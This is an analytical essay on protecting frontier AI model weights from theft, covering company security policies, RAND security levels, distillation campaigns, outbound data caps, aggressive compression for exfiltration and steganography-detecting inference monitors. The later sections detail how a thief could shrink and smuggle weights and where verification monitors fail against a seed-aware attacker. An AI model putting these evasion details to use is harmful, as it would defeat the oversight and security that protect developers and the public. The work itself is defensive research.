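Anthropic's ASL-3 measures would hinder a recruited engineer, even though such an attacker is out of scope and Anthropic did not claim that the measures would stop him. Anthropic introduced more than 100 new controls with ASL-3, and had 5.2 per cent of its staff working on security or related matters. An employee who needs the weights must use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the permission expires automatically. Anthropic also requires equivalent controls from partners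 that host its models, though how far this covers cloud providers' own staff is disputed.

### Anthropic's change of course

Until February 2026, Anthropic's policy committed it to reducing the risks from its models to acceptable levels whatever its competitors did. Version 3.0 dropped this approach, and Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons. Its tests could not show clearly whether a model had passed a threshold, which made it hard to persuade other companies and governments to act. American politics had turned towards competitiveness and growth. The company could meet ASL-3 alone, but the stricter levels might be impossible without collective action. As an example, it cited RAND's 2024 judgement that SL5 was not yet possible.

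The company says it decided against making the higher levels easy to meet because that would have undermined the policy's purpose. It put the demanding measures into its industry recommendations, which it says it "cannot commit to following" unilaterally.

The difference is largest for automated AI research. Anthropic recommends that a developer make a strong argument that theft of the weights would not make anyone, including teams backed by top-tier states, significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. It thinks this would probably require security "roughly in line with RAND SL4". The developer should also be able to withstand malicious insiders with the highest level of access, including its chief executive. A year earlier, ASL-3 had excluded much less powerful employees from the threats it covered.

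Anthropic's own plan for the same threshold is more modest. In its announcement, Anthropic describes its main security items as public goals rather than hard commitments. One goal is to fund "moonshot" projects that explore ambitious and perhaps unconventional ways to secure systems against the world's best-resourced attackers. Another is to keep central logs of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for security threats and suspicious behaviour by people or models. Anthropic had launched the moonshot projects by 2 April 2026, according to its log of policy updates.

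Such research is useful, particularly if SL5 needs devices that nobody has built. But a company can carry out every moonshot it planned and still have no defence against a top-tier state when its model crosses the threshold. The rewritten policy is more candid about this than the old one. It also removes the pressure to start building that an unconditional promise would have put on the company.

### Google's case for lower levels

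Google gives separate reasons for each threshold, which makes them easier to test. For models that help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, it recommends SL2+, which adds measures such as background checks, a dedicated insider-risk team and round-the-clock incident response to RAND's SL2. Google argues that the people such a model would help most have low to medium resources and are unlikely to be capable of even an OC3-level theft of weights.

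The weakness of this approach is that the thief and the user can be different people. A capable criminal group could steal the weights and sell them to a less capable one, or a copy stolen by a state could leak. Google lists a leak among the events that could be "highly damaging", but it sets the level of protection by what the eventual users could steal for themselves.

For cyberattacks, Google accepts that well-resourced states might want the model. It still recommends SL2+, reasoning that defenders could use AI too and society could adapt, so stricter security would probably not justify the "costs to innovation". This assumes that defenders would recover quickly, which is plausible if the model finds flaws that companies can fix within days, but less plausible if it attacks power stations whose equipment takes years to replace.

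Google recommends SL3 once a model has substantially accelerated AI development, because a thief could use the model to reach other dangerous capabilities. It doesn't recommend a higher level at that stage because it expects the acceleration to come from several models built into a company's working methods, so the weights alone would give a thief only part of the benefit. This reason mostly stops applying once a model can fully automate AI research, and Google then recommends SL4.

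All these levels depend on the company's estimate of what its model can do. Google warns that other actors may put far more effort into drawing out a model's abilities than its developer puts into testing them. A thief can also keep the weights and build better tools around them for years. A developer that bases security on today's test results should therefore leave a wide margin.

### SL4 against a top-priority operation

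On RAND's scale, SL4 can likely thwart most OC4 operations, but RAND designed SL5 for the top-priority operations of the most capable states (OC5). Anthropic names teams backed by top-tier states as a threat but recommends SL4. Google's SL4 recommendation has the same problem, even though it does not mention states. Google is concerned about an actor with enough computing power to turn the stolen model into much stronger ones, and leading states are among the few actors that have it.

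A top-tier state also runs many OC4 operations, and SL4 would help against those. But a state would use its best people and tools to steal a model that can replace a whole laboratory's researchers.

In the earlier example of defensive layers, a state with an even chance against each of SL4's four layers succeeds about 6 per cent of the time. If the model is worth $10 billion to the state, the expected gain from an attempt is about $625 million. SL4 deters the state if it has to pay the full OC5 budget of $1 billion. But if it already has the tools and the operation adds only $50 million to its spending, the expected gain is more than 12 times the added cost.

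Anthropic's recommendation is partly defensible as worded. Anthropic asks developers for the strong argument, and only estimates that making it would require SL4. A developer whose SL4 site could not withstand an OC5 operation would not have a strong argument, and would have to do more. Anthropic also says that developers need not defend against actors bound by a credible safety regime covering the whole industry. No such regime binds the most capable states today, but if they joined one, the strongest remaining thief might be an OC4 attacker.

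There is also a practical reason to recommend SL4 rather than SL5. RAND considered SL5 impossible in 2024, so a recommendation to reach it might have produced nothing. RAND's later design for inference sites weakens this argument for finished models, though not for training. SL4 makes sense as the next step, and a laboratory that reached it would be much harder to steal from. But the laboratory still could not justifiably tell the public that a top-tier state was unable to get the weights.

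### How much warning a threshold gives

ASL-3 is the best evidence that the method can work. Anthropic defined the level in 2023, published detailed plans in October 2024 and activated it in May 2025, before the company was sure that a model needed it. Going from definition to use took about 20 months. The standard did not cover targeted attacks by states and consisted largely of software, procedures and staff, whereas SL4 and SL5 also need buildings and chips, which take years.

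The companies try to get early warning. Google sets "alert thresholds" slightly below the main ones and prepares a response when a model reaches them, but it may not choose specific measures until the model reaches the main threshold. This works better for quick measures, such as changing access rules, than for slow ones, such as building a new data centre.

A developer can get little warning that a model needs stronger protection, as OpenAI found in 2026. In its 2025 framework, the company said it expected to update the document before any model reached Critical capability. On 7 August 2026, it determined that Astra, a model it was developing, might have reached that level in cybersecurity. Eleven days later, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI was still planning the update. It had defined stricter security requirements and begun to apply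 them, but a significant number of Astra workloads remained paused because they did not yet meet the requirements. The company reported "great cost and delays to frontier research".

These measures were mainly meant to contain the models after the Hugging Face breach, so they are weak evidence of how well OpenAI could keep a state out. But they show that a threshold can make a company stop work. OpenAI paused one kind of training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run of that kind on hold. It had handled an earlier threshold more smoothly. OpenAI says that in June 2025, as its models approached High capability in biology, it was already outlining further security controls.

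A company can set a late threshold if it is willing to stop for as long as the construction takes. A two-week pause is enough to move some programs into better-isolated environments. But a company that starts building an SL4 site after the threshold might have to stop for two or three years, and none of the three policies includes an unconditional commitment to do that.

Automated research makes the delay worse. One of Anthropic's tests for this threshold is whether AI progress has doubled in speed. If a secure site then takes two years to build, models will advance as far during construction as they previously did in four years. Anthropic suggests that earlier thresholds with less demanding measures may be sensible, and they look essential for parts of the defence that take years to build.

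Under the July 2026 revision, Anthropic would not consider this test met if overall AI progress were steady, even if progress would have been dramatically slower without AI's help. If other sources of progress declined and AI tools exactly made up for the loss, the pace would stay the same and the test would not be met. Yet a foreign laboratory that stole the model might double its own speed. The test suits its stated purpose of detecting runaway acceleration, but the value of a theft depends on how much the model would help the thief.

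It can be hard to tell whether a model has crossed even a well-chosen threshold. Anthropic (2026) found that its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but these tests did not show that the risk was high. Longer laboratory studies finished only after more powerful models had appeared. In February 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed an older threshold for automating research, but said that it was becoming harder to rule this out with confidence. The company has responded to such doubts by applying safeguards early. This was feasible with ASL-3, and the company could switch those safeguards off again if the model turned out not to need them, but it could not return a secure building that proved unnecessary.

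### One careful company among several

The developers' main reply to these criticisms is that one company can do little alone. Google says its recommended levels will be "of limited social utility" unless the entire field applies them. Anthropic fears that if careful developers paused development to build defences, those with the weakest protections would set the pace of AI progress, and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research.

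How much this matters for theft depends on how the thief behaves. In the example at the start of this section, one company spent $3 billion to cut its yearly chance of losing the weights from 20 to 5 per cent. Suppose a competitor has an equally good model and a 20 per cent chance of losing it. A thief that attacks only the easiest target will choose the competitor and still succeed 20 per cent of the time, so the first company's spending achieves nothing for society. But a leading state can attack both. If the attempts are independent, its chance of getting at least one model falls from 36 to 24 per cent, and the spending is worthwhile if a theft would do more than $25 billion of harm, up from $20 billion without the competitor. With four such competitors, the chance falls only from about 67 to 61 per cent, and the threshold rises to about $49 billion.

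The reply is therefore strongest when many companies have similar models, though it becomes irrelevant if someone has openly published an equally capable one. It is much weaker for a company with a clear lead, because a thief cannot get a comparable model elsewhere.

Setting security by comparison with competitors also carries a risk. Google may judge its security adequate if it matches what others apply to similar models. If every developer used this rule, none would have to strengthen its security first, and Stelling and colleagues warn that measuring risk against competitors could weaken standards collectively. OpenAI limits this danger by setting conditions for relaxing its safeguards. It must first rigorously confirm that a competitor has released a system without comparable safeguards, and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce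 the change and remain more protective than the competitor. These conditions are sensible, but companies keep the details of their security secret, so it would be hard to confirm which company is more protective.

Anthropic makes firmer promises for two situations. If all competitors with such models can make strong arguments that they have contained the risk, Anthropic will match them or delay its own work until it can. If it is clearly ahead with a model that can automate AI research, it will delay development and deployment as needed until it has a strong argument of its own or no longer believes it has a significant lead. The second promise covers the case in which one company's security matters most, but it applies only if Anthropic has "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon have such a model, and competitors do not usually reveal what they are about to finish.

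## The view that a determined state will get in anyway

People who want SL4 or SL5 disagree about when companies should build it, but agree that enough security would work. Some sceptics think no company can keep its weights from a state that wants them badly enough. Others think a company could protect them only by becoming too slow to lead, or that a state can get much of what it wants without the weights.

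### Two years against a top-priority effort

The dispute depends on what "state-proof" means. On one definition, a defence is state-proof if a Chinese attempt to steal the weights would have an 80 to 90 per cent chance of failing over two years, even if it ranked among the three most important cyberattacks of its year. This is roughly the aim of SL5, although RAND claims less, saying that SL5 could plausibly thwart "most" such operations.

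Sceptics consider even this target unreasonable for a file in daily use. A company could lock a spare copy in a vault and never open it, but a working copy has to be on accelerators that read it constantly, while engineers repair the machines, update the software and let the model's answers leave the system. An attacker needs only one of these activities to go wrong, and has two years to wait for it. RAND (2024) exempted copies in production use from its SL5 benchmark's requirement for an isolated network. It recommended a tamperproof device for them instead, but knew of no existing example.

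The sceptics' case is stronger if "top priority" means more than ranking high on a spy agency's list. RAND describes OC5 as involving up to about 1,000 people and $1 billion. A government that considered the theft as important as its own survival would commit more. Sceptics think that no defence would then have an 80 per cent chance of lasting two years, so the company's only safe choice would be not to create the model.

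Another complaint, which has some merit, is that RAND's 38 attack methods leave out some ordinary spycraft. When Brass-Gershovich and colleagues adapted the list to research secrets in 2026, they added six methods, including surveillance from outside the building and elicitation, in which a spy draws information out of someone in conversation. A spy could use what he overhears to plan a theft of model weights, though he could not get two terabytes of weights by eavesdropping.

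RAND partly agreed with the sceptics. It judged in 2024 that off-the-shelf products and standard industry practice could not protect an internet-connected system from a determined and capable state, and that SL5 was not yet possible. Some of the specialists it consulted claimed that no system could ever significantly hinder an OC5 operation, while others thought that SL3 would stop every attacker. Experienced people who disagree this much probably have little shared evidence, so neither extreme deserves much weight.

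RAND's 2026 design shows how, at least in theory, a site that only runs finished models could reach SL5, contrary to the claim that SL5 is impossible for any model in use. The design does not help a laboratory that is still training its model.

Defenders of SL5 can also reply that a company doesn't have to protect the weights forever. If the risk is constant, a 90 per cent chance of keeping them safe for two years means about a 5 per cent chance of losing them in the first year, when an ordinary model is worth most. By the second year, competitors may have overtaken the model. Even a leading state can run only a handful of OC5 operations, so spending years on a single laboratory means giving up another target.

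This reply works less well for dangerous abilities, which go out of date more slowly. A model that can design a new pathogen may be just as dangerous after better models appear. A defence with a 90 per cent chance of lasting each two-year period has only a 59 per cent chance of lasting ten years. If three companies have such models and equally good defences, the chance that at least one loses its weights within two years is 27 per cent, assuming the attempts are independent.

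A state-proof defence in this sense would not make theft prohibitively expensive either. If the weights are worth $10 billion to a state, a 10 to 20 per cent chance of getting them is worth $1 billion to $2 billion. That covers the full OC5 budget, and it is at least 20 times the extra $50 million that a state would spend if it already had its tools. The state would therefore have good reason to try even though it would probably fail.

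### Too secure to lead

Sceptics argue that even if a company could keep a state out, the necessary security would slow the company so much that a less careful competitor would overtake it, and the state would then steal the competitor's weights. Members of the team behind RAND's 2024 study accept part of this argument. In an essay for the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, they write that a company that invests heavily in security puts itself at a disadvantage if other leading companies don't do the same.

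If a laboratory is six months ahead of a foreign rival and strict security slows its research by 20 per cent, it loses 2.4 months of its lead every year. A theft would erase at most the whole six months. If the lead were all that mattered, the security would be worthwhile only if it cut the yearly chance of theft by more than 40 percentage points, which would be hard to achieve. With a 5 per cent slowdown, the threshold drops to 10 points. The sceptics are therefore right if the slowdown is large, but its size is uncertain. The specialists RAND consulted disagreed even on how many people should have access to the weights. Some thought security was impossible unless the number fell to the low tens, while others thought such a cut was unnecessary or unworkable.

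Sceptics also predict that companies will claim to have high security without providing it. In their scenario, a security team says that only full isolation will give the protection management has asked for, management refuses, and the company installs something weaker and calls it equivalent. RAND's SL5 benchmark requires a "completely isolated network" but allows it strictly limited external connections, which could be read as a hint of this. The connections may be there simply because a model is useless if it can't receive questions and send answers. But a company under commercial pressure could widen any connection that is permitted.

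The IFP essay answers that building SL5 as an option does not slow AI progress. This is true, but progress would slow once a company used the option. To reduce that slowdown, Thiergart and colleagues call for a "productivity-optimised" standard, and their draft keeps the slowest procedures close to the weights. A government could also impose the same rules on every domestic laboratory so that none would fall behind another, though all could still fall behind laboratories abroad.

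Theft also puts more at risk than a company's lead. If the stolen model could help someone build a biological weapon, the public would benefit from the security even if the company lost its lead by paying for it. The company would have little commercial reason to make that trade, so the sceptics may be right about what companies will do even if their advice is wrong.

### Copying a model through its public interface

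A rival can acquire some of a model's abilities by distillation, which means sending the model large numbers of questions and training its own model on the answers. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a paper from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, points out that this gets around the defences companies have built for their weights. The rival can also use the stronger model to remove errors from the rival's training data or to grade the rival model's attempts at hard problems. The stronger model's step-by-step reasoning is especially useful. Many American developers hide it, but users can sometimes trick a model into revealing it.

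Anthropic has accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of conducting more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. CNAS cites an estimate that these contained between 150 billion and 400 billion tokens. The research group Epoch AI estimated that DeepSeek used 6.4 billion tokens of worked examples to train its R1 model. CNAS says that the extracted text, even divided among three companies, exceeds this figure by "orders of magnitude", but by its own numbers each company's share would be about 8 to 21 times as large, or roughly one order of magnitude.

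The campaigns were hard to stop. One network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once, and its operators replaced any account that a provider closed. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Rivals may not need their own accounts. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) reports that foreign developers have bought logs of legitimate users' conversations with American models. A provider would have had no reason to block those users.

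It is unclear how much distillation helps. Measuring this would require training the same model twice, with and without the distilled data, which CNAS estimates would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Chinese models come closer to American ones on coding and science tests than on abstract puzzles. Distillation could explain this pattern, but so could developers concentrating on skills that customers pay for. CNAS argues that companies in a fiercely competitive market would not keep distilling unless it was worthwhile. That is probably true, but querying a model is cheap compared with training one, so distillation could be worthwhile without giving them anything close to the original.

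Distillation also requires access to the model's answers. A laboratory can keep its most capable model for internal use, and may want to if the model is worth more for research than as a product. A foreign rival would then have to steal the weights or break into the laboratory's systems to use the model. Distillation is therefore a good argument against paying for SL5 to protect a public chatbot, but a much weaker one against paying for it to protect an internal model that automates AI research.

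Openly published models raise a similar doubt. According to *Red Lines* (2026), a report on the national security risks of Chinese AI, at least seven Chinese developers now release highly capable models with open weights. If such models trail the frontier by only a few months, as sceptics argue, a thief gains only those months. That lead is worth little to a state if the stolen model is just a slightly better chatbot, but it could be worth a great deal if the model doubles the speed of research, because the thief could use that time to build the next model.

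### Secrets that fit in a person's head

A state that cannot get the weights may still learn how to make them. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models Is a National Security Priority* describes two cases of lost or allegedly stolen know-how. In 2023, a breach of OpenAI's internal messaging system exposed details of the company's designs, and in 2024, American prosecutors charged a former Google employee with stealing AI trade secrets.

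Such secrets can be very valuable. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite research on language models from 2012 to 2023, which found that better techniques halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months, a nearly threefold gain each year. A state with a third of its rival's computing power could therefore, in principle, make up the difference by stealing a year's worth of techniques.

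To find out what protection would take, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted 20 specialists and extended RAND's framework to what they call algorithmic insights. They kept RAND's five classes of attacker and defined five insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, which add measures to those that protect the weights. A company can choose different levels for its weights and its insights, such as SL4 for the weights and ISL2 for the insights.

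The specialists found insights harder to contain than weights. From SL2 upwards, a company can keep its weights on servers and off every laptop, but its techniques are also in code, documents, messages and the memories of its staff. Many engineers need these techniques to do their jobs, and outsiders can sometimes infer one from a model's behaviour. The most valuable ideas are not always the largest or most complicated, so a company cannot rely on size to protect them as it can with weights. The specialists thought that even amateurs could exploit some weaknesses, including exposed passwords, badly configured systems and former employees.

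The main defence is to divide the secrets so that few people know all of them. ISL1 adds little to ordinary good practice, but the higher levels increasingly change how people work.

| Level | How the company divides its secrets | Examples of other restrictions |
|---|---|---|
| ISL2 | Sensitive research goes only to teams that need it | Security training; formal procedures when employees leave |
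| ISL3 | Formal compartments have code words and lists of authorised people | No personal devices for AI research; controls on copying text and capturing screens |
| ISL4 | Encryption separates the compartments | Strict rules on foreign travel; staff report relationships; no AI coding assistants that run on outside computers |
| ISL5 | Nobody works in more than one of the top compartments | No remote work on protected insights; living quarters on site |

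Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect security and productivity to conflict more sharply for insights than for weights. A company can put most of the restrictions on weights around a few machines, but restrictions on insights have to cover people's conversations and travel. The ISL5 rule on compartments is particularly awkward because AI researchers often need to combine ideas from several areas. The specialists generally did not deny that strong security was necessary or that it had drawbacks, but they disagreed about whether the secrets were worth those drawbacks.

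Even so, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call the problem "not intractable". Others may also publish a stolen idea or replace it within weeks. A rival that has the techniques but not the weights must still pay for a training run and wait for it to finish. Guarding the weights therefore delays a rival even if the techniques leak, but it cannot preserve a lead for long.

### Planning for a stolen copy

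Someone who expects the theft to succeed can prepare for its consequences. RAND considers plans to limit the harm after a theft important, but left them outside its 2024 study. If a model is good at finding flaws in software, for example, its developer could use it before any theft to help the makers of important software fix those flaws. A state that later stole the model would find fewer flaws to exploit.

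This plan assumes that defenders can finish preparing before the thief starts using the model, which is more plausible for software than for biological weapons. Because the victim may not notice the theft for years, preparations would have to begin once the model had the dangerous ability, whether or not anyone had detected an intruder. Companies would also have to admit to investors and governments that their defences would probably fail. They are reluctant to do that, so this plan may be as hard to win support for as SL5. The two can be combined, since security that delays the theft by two years gives everyone else two years to prepare.

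Governments could also try to limit what a thief can do with a stolen model. CNAS recommends continued controls on exports of advanced chips to China, partly because computing power limits how widely Chinese developers can deploy their models. The same limit would apply to a stolen model. But CNAS describes how Chinese developers get around the controls by smuggling chips, renting computers abroad and using chips made in China. A chip shortage also limits only the number of copies that can run, so the controls work best against harms that need millions of copies, such as automating a large part of an economy.

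CNAS would add sanctions, first on the intermediaries who resell access to American models and then, if distillation continues, on the Chinese developers. To impose sanctions, a government has to know whom to punish. Distillation leaves prompts and accounts in the provider's records, but a state that runs a stolen model on its own computers leaves no such records, so the threat of sanctions would deter it less.

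Sceptics who trust neither defences nor preparation can turn to agreements between states. A promise not to steal weights would be hard to enforce because the victim may never learn of a theft. Distillation leaves far more evidence, yet Tom's Hardware reports that China rejects American accusations of it and has threatened countermeasures if the United States uses them to hold back Chinese AI.

States might do better to agree not to build the most dangerous models, since large data centres are easier to find than copied files. Each state would have to believe that the others were complying, and that it would be safer without such a model than with one its rivals might steal. The agreement would also need to cover every country able to train such a model, or states would steal from a laboratory outside it instead.

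## Can a limit on outgoing data keep the weights inside?

A model in use has to send its answers out, which is one reason sceptics doubt that a company can guard a working copy. An outbound cap lets the answers through but keeps the connection too slow for the weights. Hardware at the edge of the weight enclave limits how many bits can leave per second, so even an intruder who controls every server inside has to send terabytes through a slow link. Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026) point out in *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* that if only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre, nobody can have stolen more than 10 gigabytes of data.

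A cap on outgoing data works even if nobody ever notices the intruder, which is useful against states whose intrusions can last for years. But it fails if the intruder can reprogram the device that enforces it or get the weights out a faster way, such as on a portable drive.

### How long a theft takes

The time a thief needs is

*T* = *S* / (*R* × *u* × *k*)

where

- *T* is the time in seconds
- *S* is the size of the weights in bits
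- *R* is the cap in bits per second
- *u* is the share of the outgoing bits that carry stolen data, from 0 to 1
- *k* is the number of times smaller the thief can make the weights before sending them.

Suppose a model has one trillion weights of one byte each. That is one terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. If the cap is 1 megabit per second and the thief uses all of it, copying the weights out takes 8 million seconds, or about 93 days. If the thief first shrinks them tenfold, it takes about nine days.

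The cap also limits useful work. At four bytes per token, it allows about 31,000 tokens of output per second. If each running copy of the model writes 50 tokens per second, that is enough for about 600 copies. This may be enough for a laboratory's own researchers, but it is far too little for a popular chatbot. In February 2024, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company was generating about 100 billion words per day. At six bytes per word, that is 600 gigabytes per day. A thief who could use a channel of that size could take the one-terabyte model in under two days.

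A laboratory also has to count every copy of the model when it sets the limit. If ten enclaves hold the same weights and each has its own cap of 1 megabit per second, a thief who has broken into all ten can take a different tenth from each. The theft then takes about nine days instead of 93, even without compression.

### Making the weights smaller

Companies often compress their models, but only to about a quarter of the original size, because they want them to still run quickly. A thief can accept a damaged copy and repair it later. In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) tested how much smaller a thief could make the file this way.

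One compression method divides each layer's weights into small groups and replaces each group with the closest match from a short list of typical groups. The file then needs to hold only the list and each match's position in it. The method compresses the remaining errors in the same way, up to four times. After the model is unpacked, further training repairs it. For Qwen2-1.5B, an open model with 1.5 billion weights, this training used one billion tokens, or about 0.01 per cent of the amount in its original training.

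The table shows the repaired models' scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing earns about 25 per cent.

| Model | Bits per weight | Reduction in size | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 16 (original) | None | 56.5% |
| | 2.03 | 8 times | 55.5% |
| | 1.15 | 14 times | 54.9% |
| | 0.58 | 28 times | 48.4% |
| Qwen2-7B | 16 (original) | None | 70.5% |
| | 3.01 | 5 times | 65.5% |
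| | 2.26 | 7 times | 61.2% |
| | 1.5 | 11 times | 48.5% |

The smaller model lost very little performance when compressed fourteenfold. Random weights given the same repair training scored no better than guessing, so the model's abilities came from the compressed file, not the repair training. The larger model did much worse, losing 22 points when compressed elevenfold. However, Brown and colleagues gave it only 50 million tokens of repair training, so the loss may be due more to limited repair than to the model's size.

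They also suggest, on much weaker evidence, that a thief could shrink Llama-3-70B, which has 70 billion weights, by a factor of 160, to 0.1 bits per weight. They found a very low average squared difference between the original and compressed weights, but did not fully test the compressed model. If the weights were independent draws from a bell curve, even a perfect compressor would lose about 87 per cent of their variance at 0.1 bits each. Real weights have more structure, so the claim could be true, but it needs a working compressed model to support it.

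Tenfold compression is therefore a reasonable assumption for the one-terabyte example. It would leave 0.8 bits per weight, which is between the two strongest settings for Qwen2-1.5B. Nobody has published such a test on a frontier model, and a cautious laboratory would allow for more compression.

Brown and colleagues also estimated how long a theft would take from a public service with no special cap. Their thief has taken over the servers and hides the weights in answers to 200,000 fake accounts, using a tenth of the bits in each answer. The model has 1.8 trillion weights of two bytes each, and the thief shrinks it 32-fold. Their assumptions give these times:

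| What each account receives per day | Full weights | Compressed weights |
|---|---|---|
| Ten pages of text | 16 years | 6 months |
| The text and one image | 4 months | 4 days |
| The above and 30 minutes of speech | 6 days | 4 hours |
| The above and 30 minutes of video | 4 hours | 7 minutes |

If the company has a 0.1 per cent chance of noticing the theft each day, compression raises the chance that the text-only theft succeeds from about 0.25 per cent to 83 per cent. This estimate may overstate the thief's chances, because it leaves out the computing work of compressing the weights on the company's machines, which could attract attention, and keeps the daily chance of detection the same however much the thief sends.

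Adding one image per day makes the theft about 51 times faster, a bigger effect than the compression has. A company can avoid much of this speedup by producing images, speech and video on separate machines, so that the servers holding the language model's weights need to send only text.

### Three ways to spoil the stolen copy

Brown and colleagues tried three defences that change the weights. The first makes the weights harder to compress. They trained a small model further while penalising similarities between rows of its weights, which made the compressed file about 3 to 10 per cent larger. In the capped enclave, a 10 per cent larger file would add less than a day to a nine-day theft.

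The second defence changes the weights at regular intervals without changing what the model does. Some pairs of matrices in a model affect its output only through their product, so the company can multiply one by a new matrix and the other by that matrix's inverse. Pieces stolen at different times no longer fit together, but a thief can use standard algebra to bring them back towards a common form. Brown and colleagues did this for one layer, and needed only tens of training steps to make that layer useful again inside a smaller model. Recovering all the layers at once proved much harder, so the defence may still slow a thief.

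The third is a watermark, a hidden pattern in the weights that records when and where the company loaded that copy. Adding it to one layer took a tenth of a second, and it survived further training on 1.2 million tokens. Brown and colleagues consider it the most promising of the three because it takes little compute and is effective. But they did not test it against deliberate attempts to remove it, and heavy compression, which discards fine detail, might also damage it. A watermark also helps only if the company can examine the stolen weights, and a state that runs them in secret has no reason to allow that.

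### Making the answers smaller

A laboratory can respond to compression of the weights by lowering the cap, and it can compress its own traffic to make up for the lost capacity. Text compresses well because it is very predictable. If the sender and receiver have the same small language model, the sender can use very few bits for words to which the model assigns a high probability and more bits for unlikely ones.

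Rinberg and colleagues tested this on real chatbot conversations. They used small add-ons trained for different topics, and a program that chose the add-on based on the user's prompt. The compressed text took up about 10 per cent of its original size. They count an uncompressed token as about 17 bits, so compression would leave roughly 1.7 bits per token. The laboratory in the example could then lower its cap from 1 megabit to about 53 kilobits per second and still send 31,000 tokens per second. Stealing weights that had been compressed tenfold would take almost six months instead of nine days.

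The sender and receiver must compute exactly the same predictions, but chips can produce slightly different results when they add the same numbers in a different order. Even a small mismatch can make the rest of a message unreadable. The receiver also has to run a language model to decompress every answer.

A more extreme scheme keeps all of the strongest model's text inside. A weaker model outside writes a draft answer and ten yes-or-no questions about it. The strong model answers the questions, which sends out only ten bits. One set of tests used problems that Anthropic's small Haiku model had failed but the larger Opus had solved. With ten replies from Opus, Haiku solved between 7 and 72 per cent of them, depending on the benchmark.

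These results overstate how much knowledge crossed the boundary. Opus had the correct answers when it replied, which it would not have for a new research problem. Haiku also improved when it answered its own questions. On a set of school mathematics problems, it recovered 19 per cent alone and 23 per cent with Opus. The scheme might suit a laboratory that wants a powerful model to check plans or choose between experiments, but it could not replace the model's full answers.

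### Checking the answers for hidden data

A compromised server could hide stolen data in ordinary answers, for example by writing "big" for a 0 and "large" for a 1, a technique known as steganography. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) propose a check based on how servers choose words in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*. At each step, the model gives every possible next token a probability, and the server picks one using random-looking numbers calculated from a starting value called the seed. Anyone with the same model, prompt and seed can repeat the choice and detect a fault if, for instance, the seed gives "big" but the server wrote "large".

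The company logs every prompt, answer and random seed. A separate verification server selects some of the answers at random and checks them with a trusted copy of the model. It reads each prompt and answer in one pass and computes which token the server that wrote the answer should have chosen at each position. This is typically three to ten times as fast as generating the answer again.

Even honest servers sometimes choose different tokens with the same seed, because tiny numerical differences can decide between two tokens that are almost tied. So the verifier estimates how likely an honest server would have been to choose each token with that seed. It classes a token as "safe" if it is likely enough. An unlikely token is "suspicious" if it was among the model's top choices before the random numbers were applied, and "dangerous" if it was not. The company can then investigate, regenerate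 the answer or slow down the account involved.

The verifier limits how much a thief can hide in the model's output, whatever code the thief invents. If the verifier would accept only one token at some position, the thief can hide nothing there. Two acceptable tokens allow one hidden bit, and eight allow three. In the experiments, numerical differences made more than one token acceptable at only about 2 per cent of positions.

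Rinberg and colleagues tested four open models with 3 billion to 30 billion weights. For the largest, they calculated that a thief could use less than 0.5 per cent of the information in the answers, while the verifier wrongly flagged fewer than 1 per cent of honest tokens. A theft would therefore take more than 200 times as long. If the same limit held in the capped enclave, *u* would drop from 1 to 0.005, and the theft would take about 50 years instead of 93 days, or about five years with tenfold compression.

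The company does not need to check every answer. If it sends out a terabyte of text per day in two-kilobyte answers, and 1 per cent of them are malicious, checking one in 5,000 would include about 1,000 malicious answers per day.

The method works only if the thief cannot alter the logs, take over the verifier, predict which answers it will check, or send data by other means, such as the timing of the answers. The thief may also find prompts that produce more near-ties than the 500 in the experiment. The verifier needs its own copy of the weights, which the company must also guard. Finally, the method covers only text that the model writes, but researchers also take charts and measurements out of an enclave.

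### Turning small signs into an alarm

Rinberg and colleagues left each company to decide how to combine the results for individual tokens into an alarm. In *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026) tested a simple rule that raises the alarm at the first dangerous token. Against a thief who did not know the seed, the rule missed every attack on all four models, yet it raised an alarm in every honest series of 250 answers. It missed the attacks because the thief used only the model's top choices, which the verifier never classes as dangerous. The false alarms occurred because numerical differences occasionally produced a low-ranked token on an honest server. To get the benefit of the 0.5 per cent limit, a company therefore also has to act when suspicious tokens become too common.

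Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues designed a better alarm that adds up weak evidence over many answers. For each answer, it records whether the server chose the wrong token at a position where the right one should have won clearly. Suppose this happens in at most 10 per cent of honest answers. The monitor starts with a score of 1. At its boldest setting, it multiplies the score by 5.5 after an answer with such an error and by 0.5 after one without. For an honest server, the average multiplier is at most

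0.1 × 5.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 1

so the score has no tendency to grow. If an attack raises the error rate to 40 per cent, the score typically reaches 200 after about 20 answers, and the monitor raises the alarm. An honest server has at most a 0.5 per cent chance of ever reaching 200, however long the monitoring lasts. The real monitor combines seven definitions of a clear win and adapts its multipliers. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues put its total risk of a false alarm at no more than 1 per cent, which includes the chance that they measured the honest error rate wrongly.

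In every simulated series, this monitor caught the thief who did not know the seed, usually within 6 to 14 answers, and it raised no false alarms. A thief who knows the seed is harder to catch, because they can limit their deviations to near-ties, where honest servers also deviate. On the model Qwen3-32B, the monitor caught this thief in every series at a leak of 0.026 bits per token, but in only 5.6 per cent of series at 0.010. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, it never caught the thief within 250 answers, even at 0.030 bits per token.

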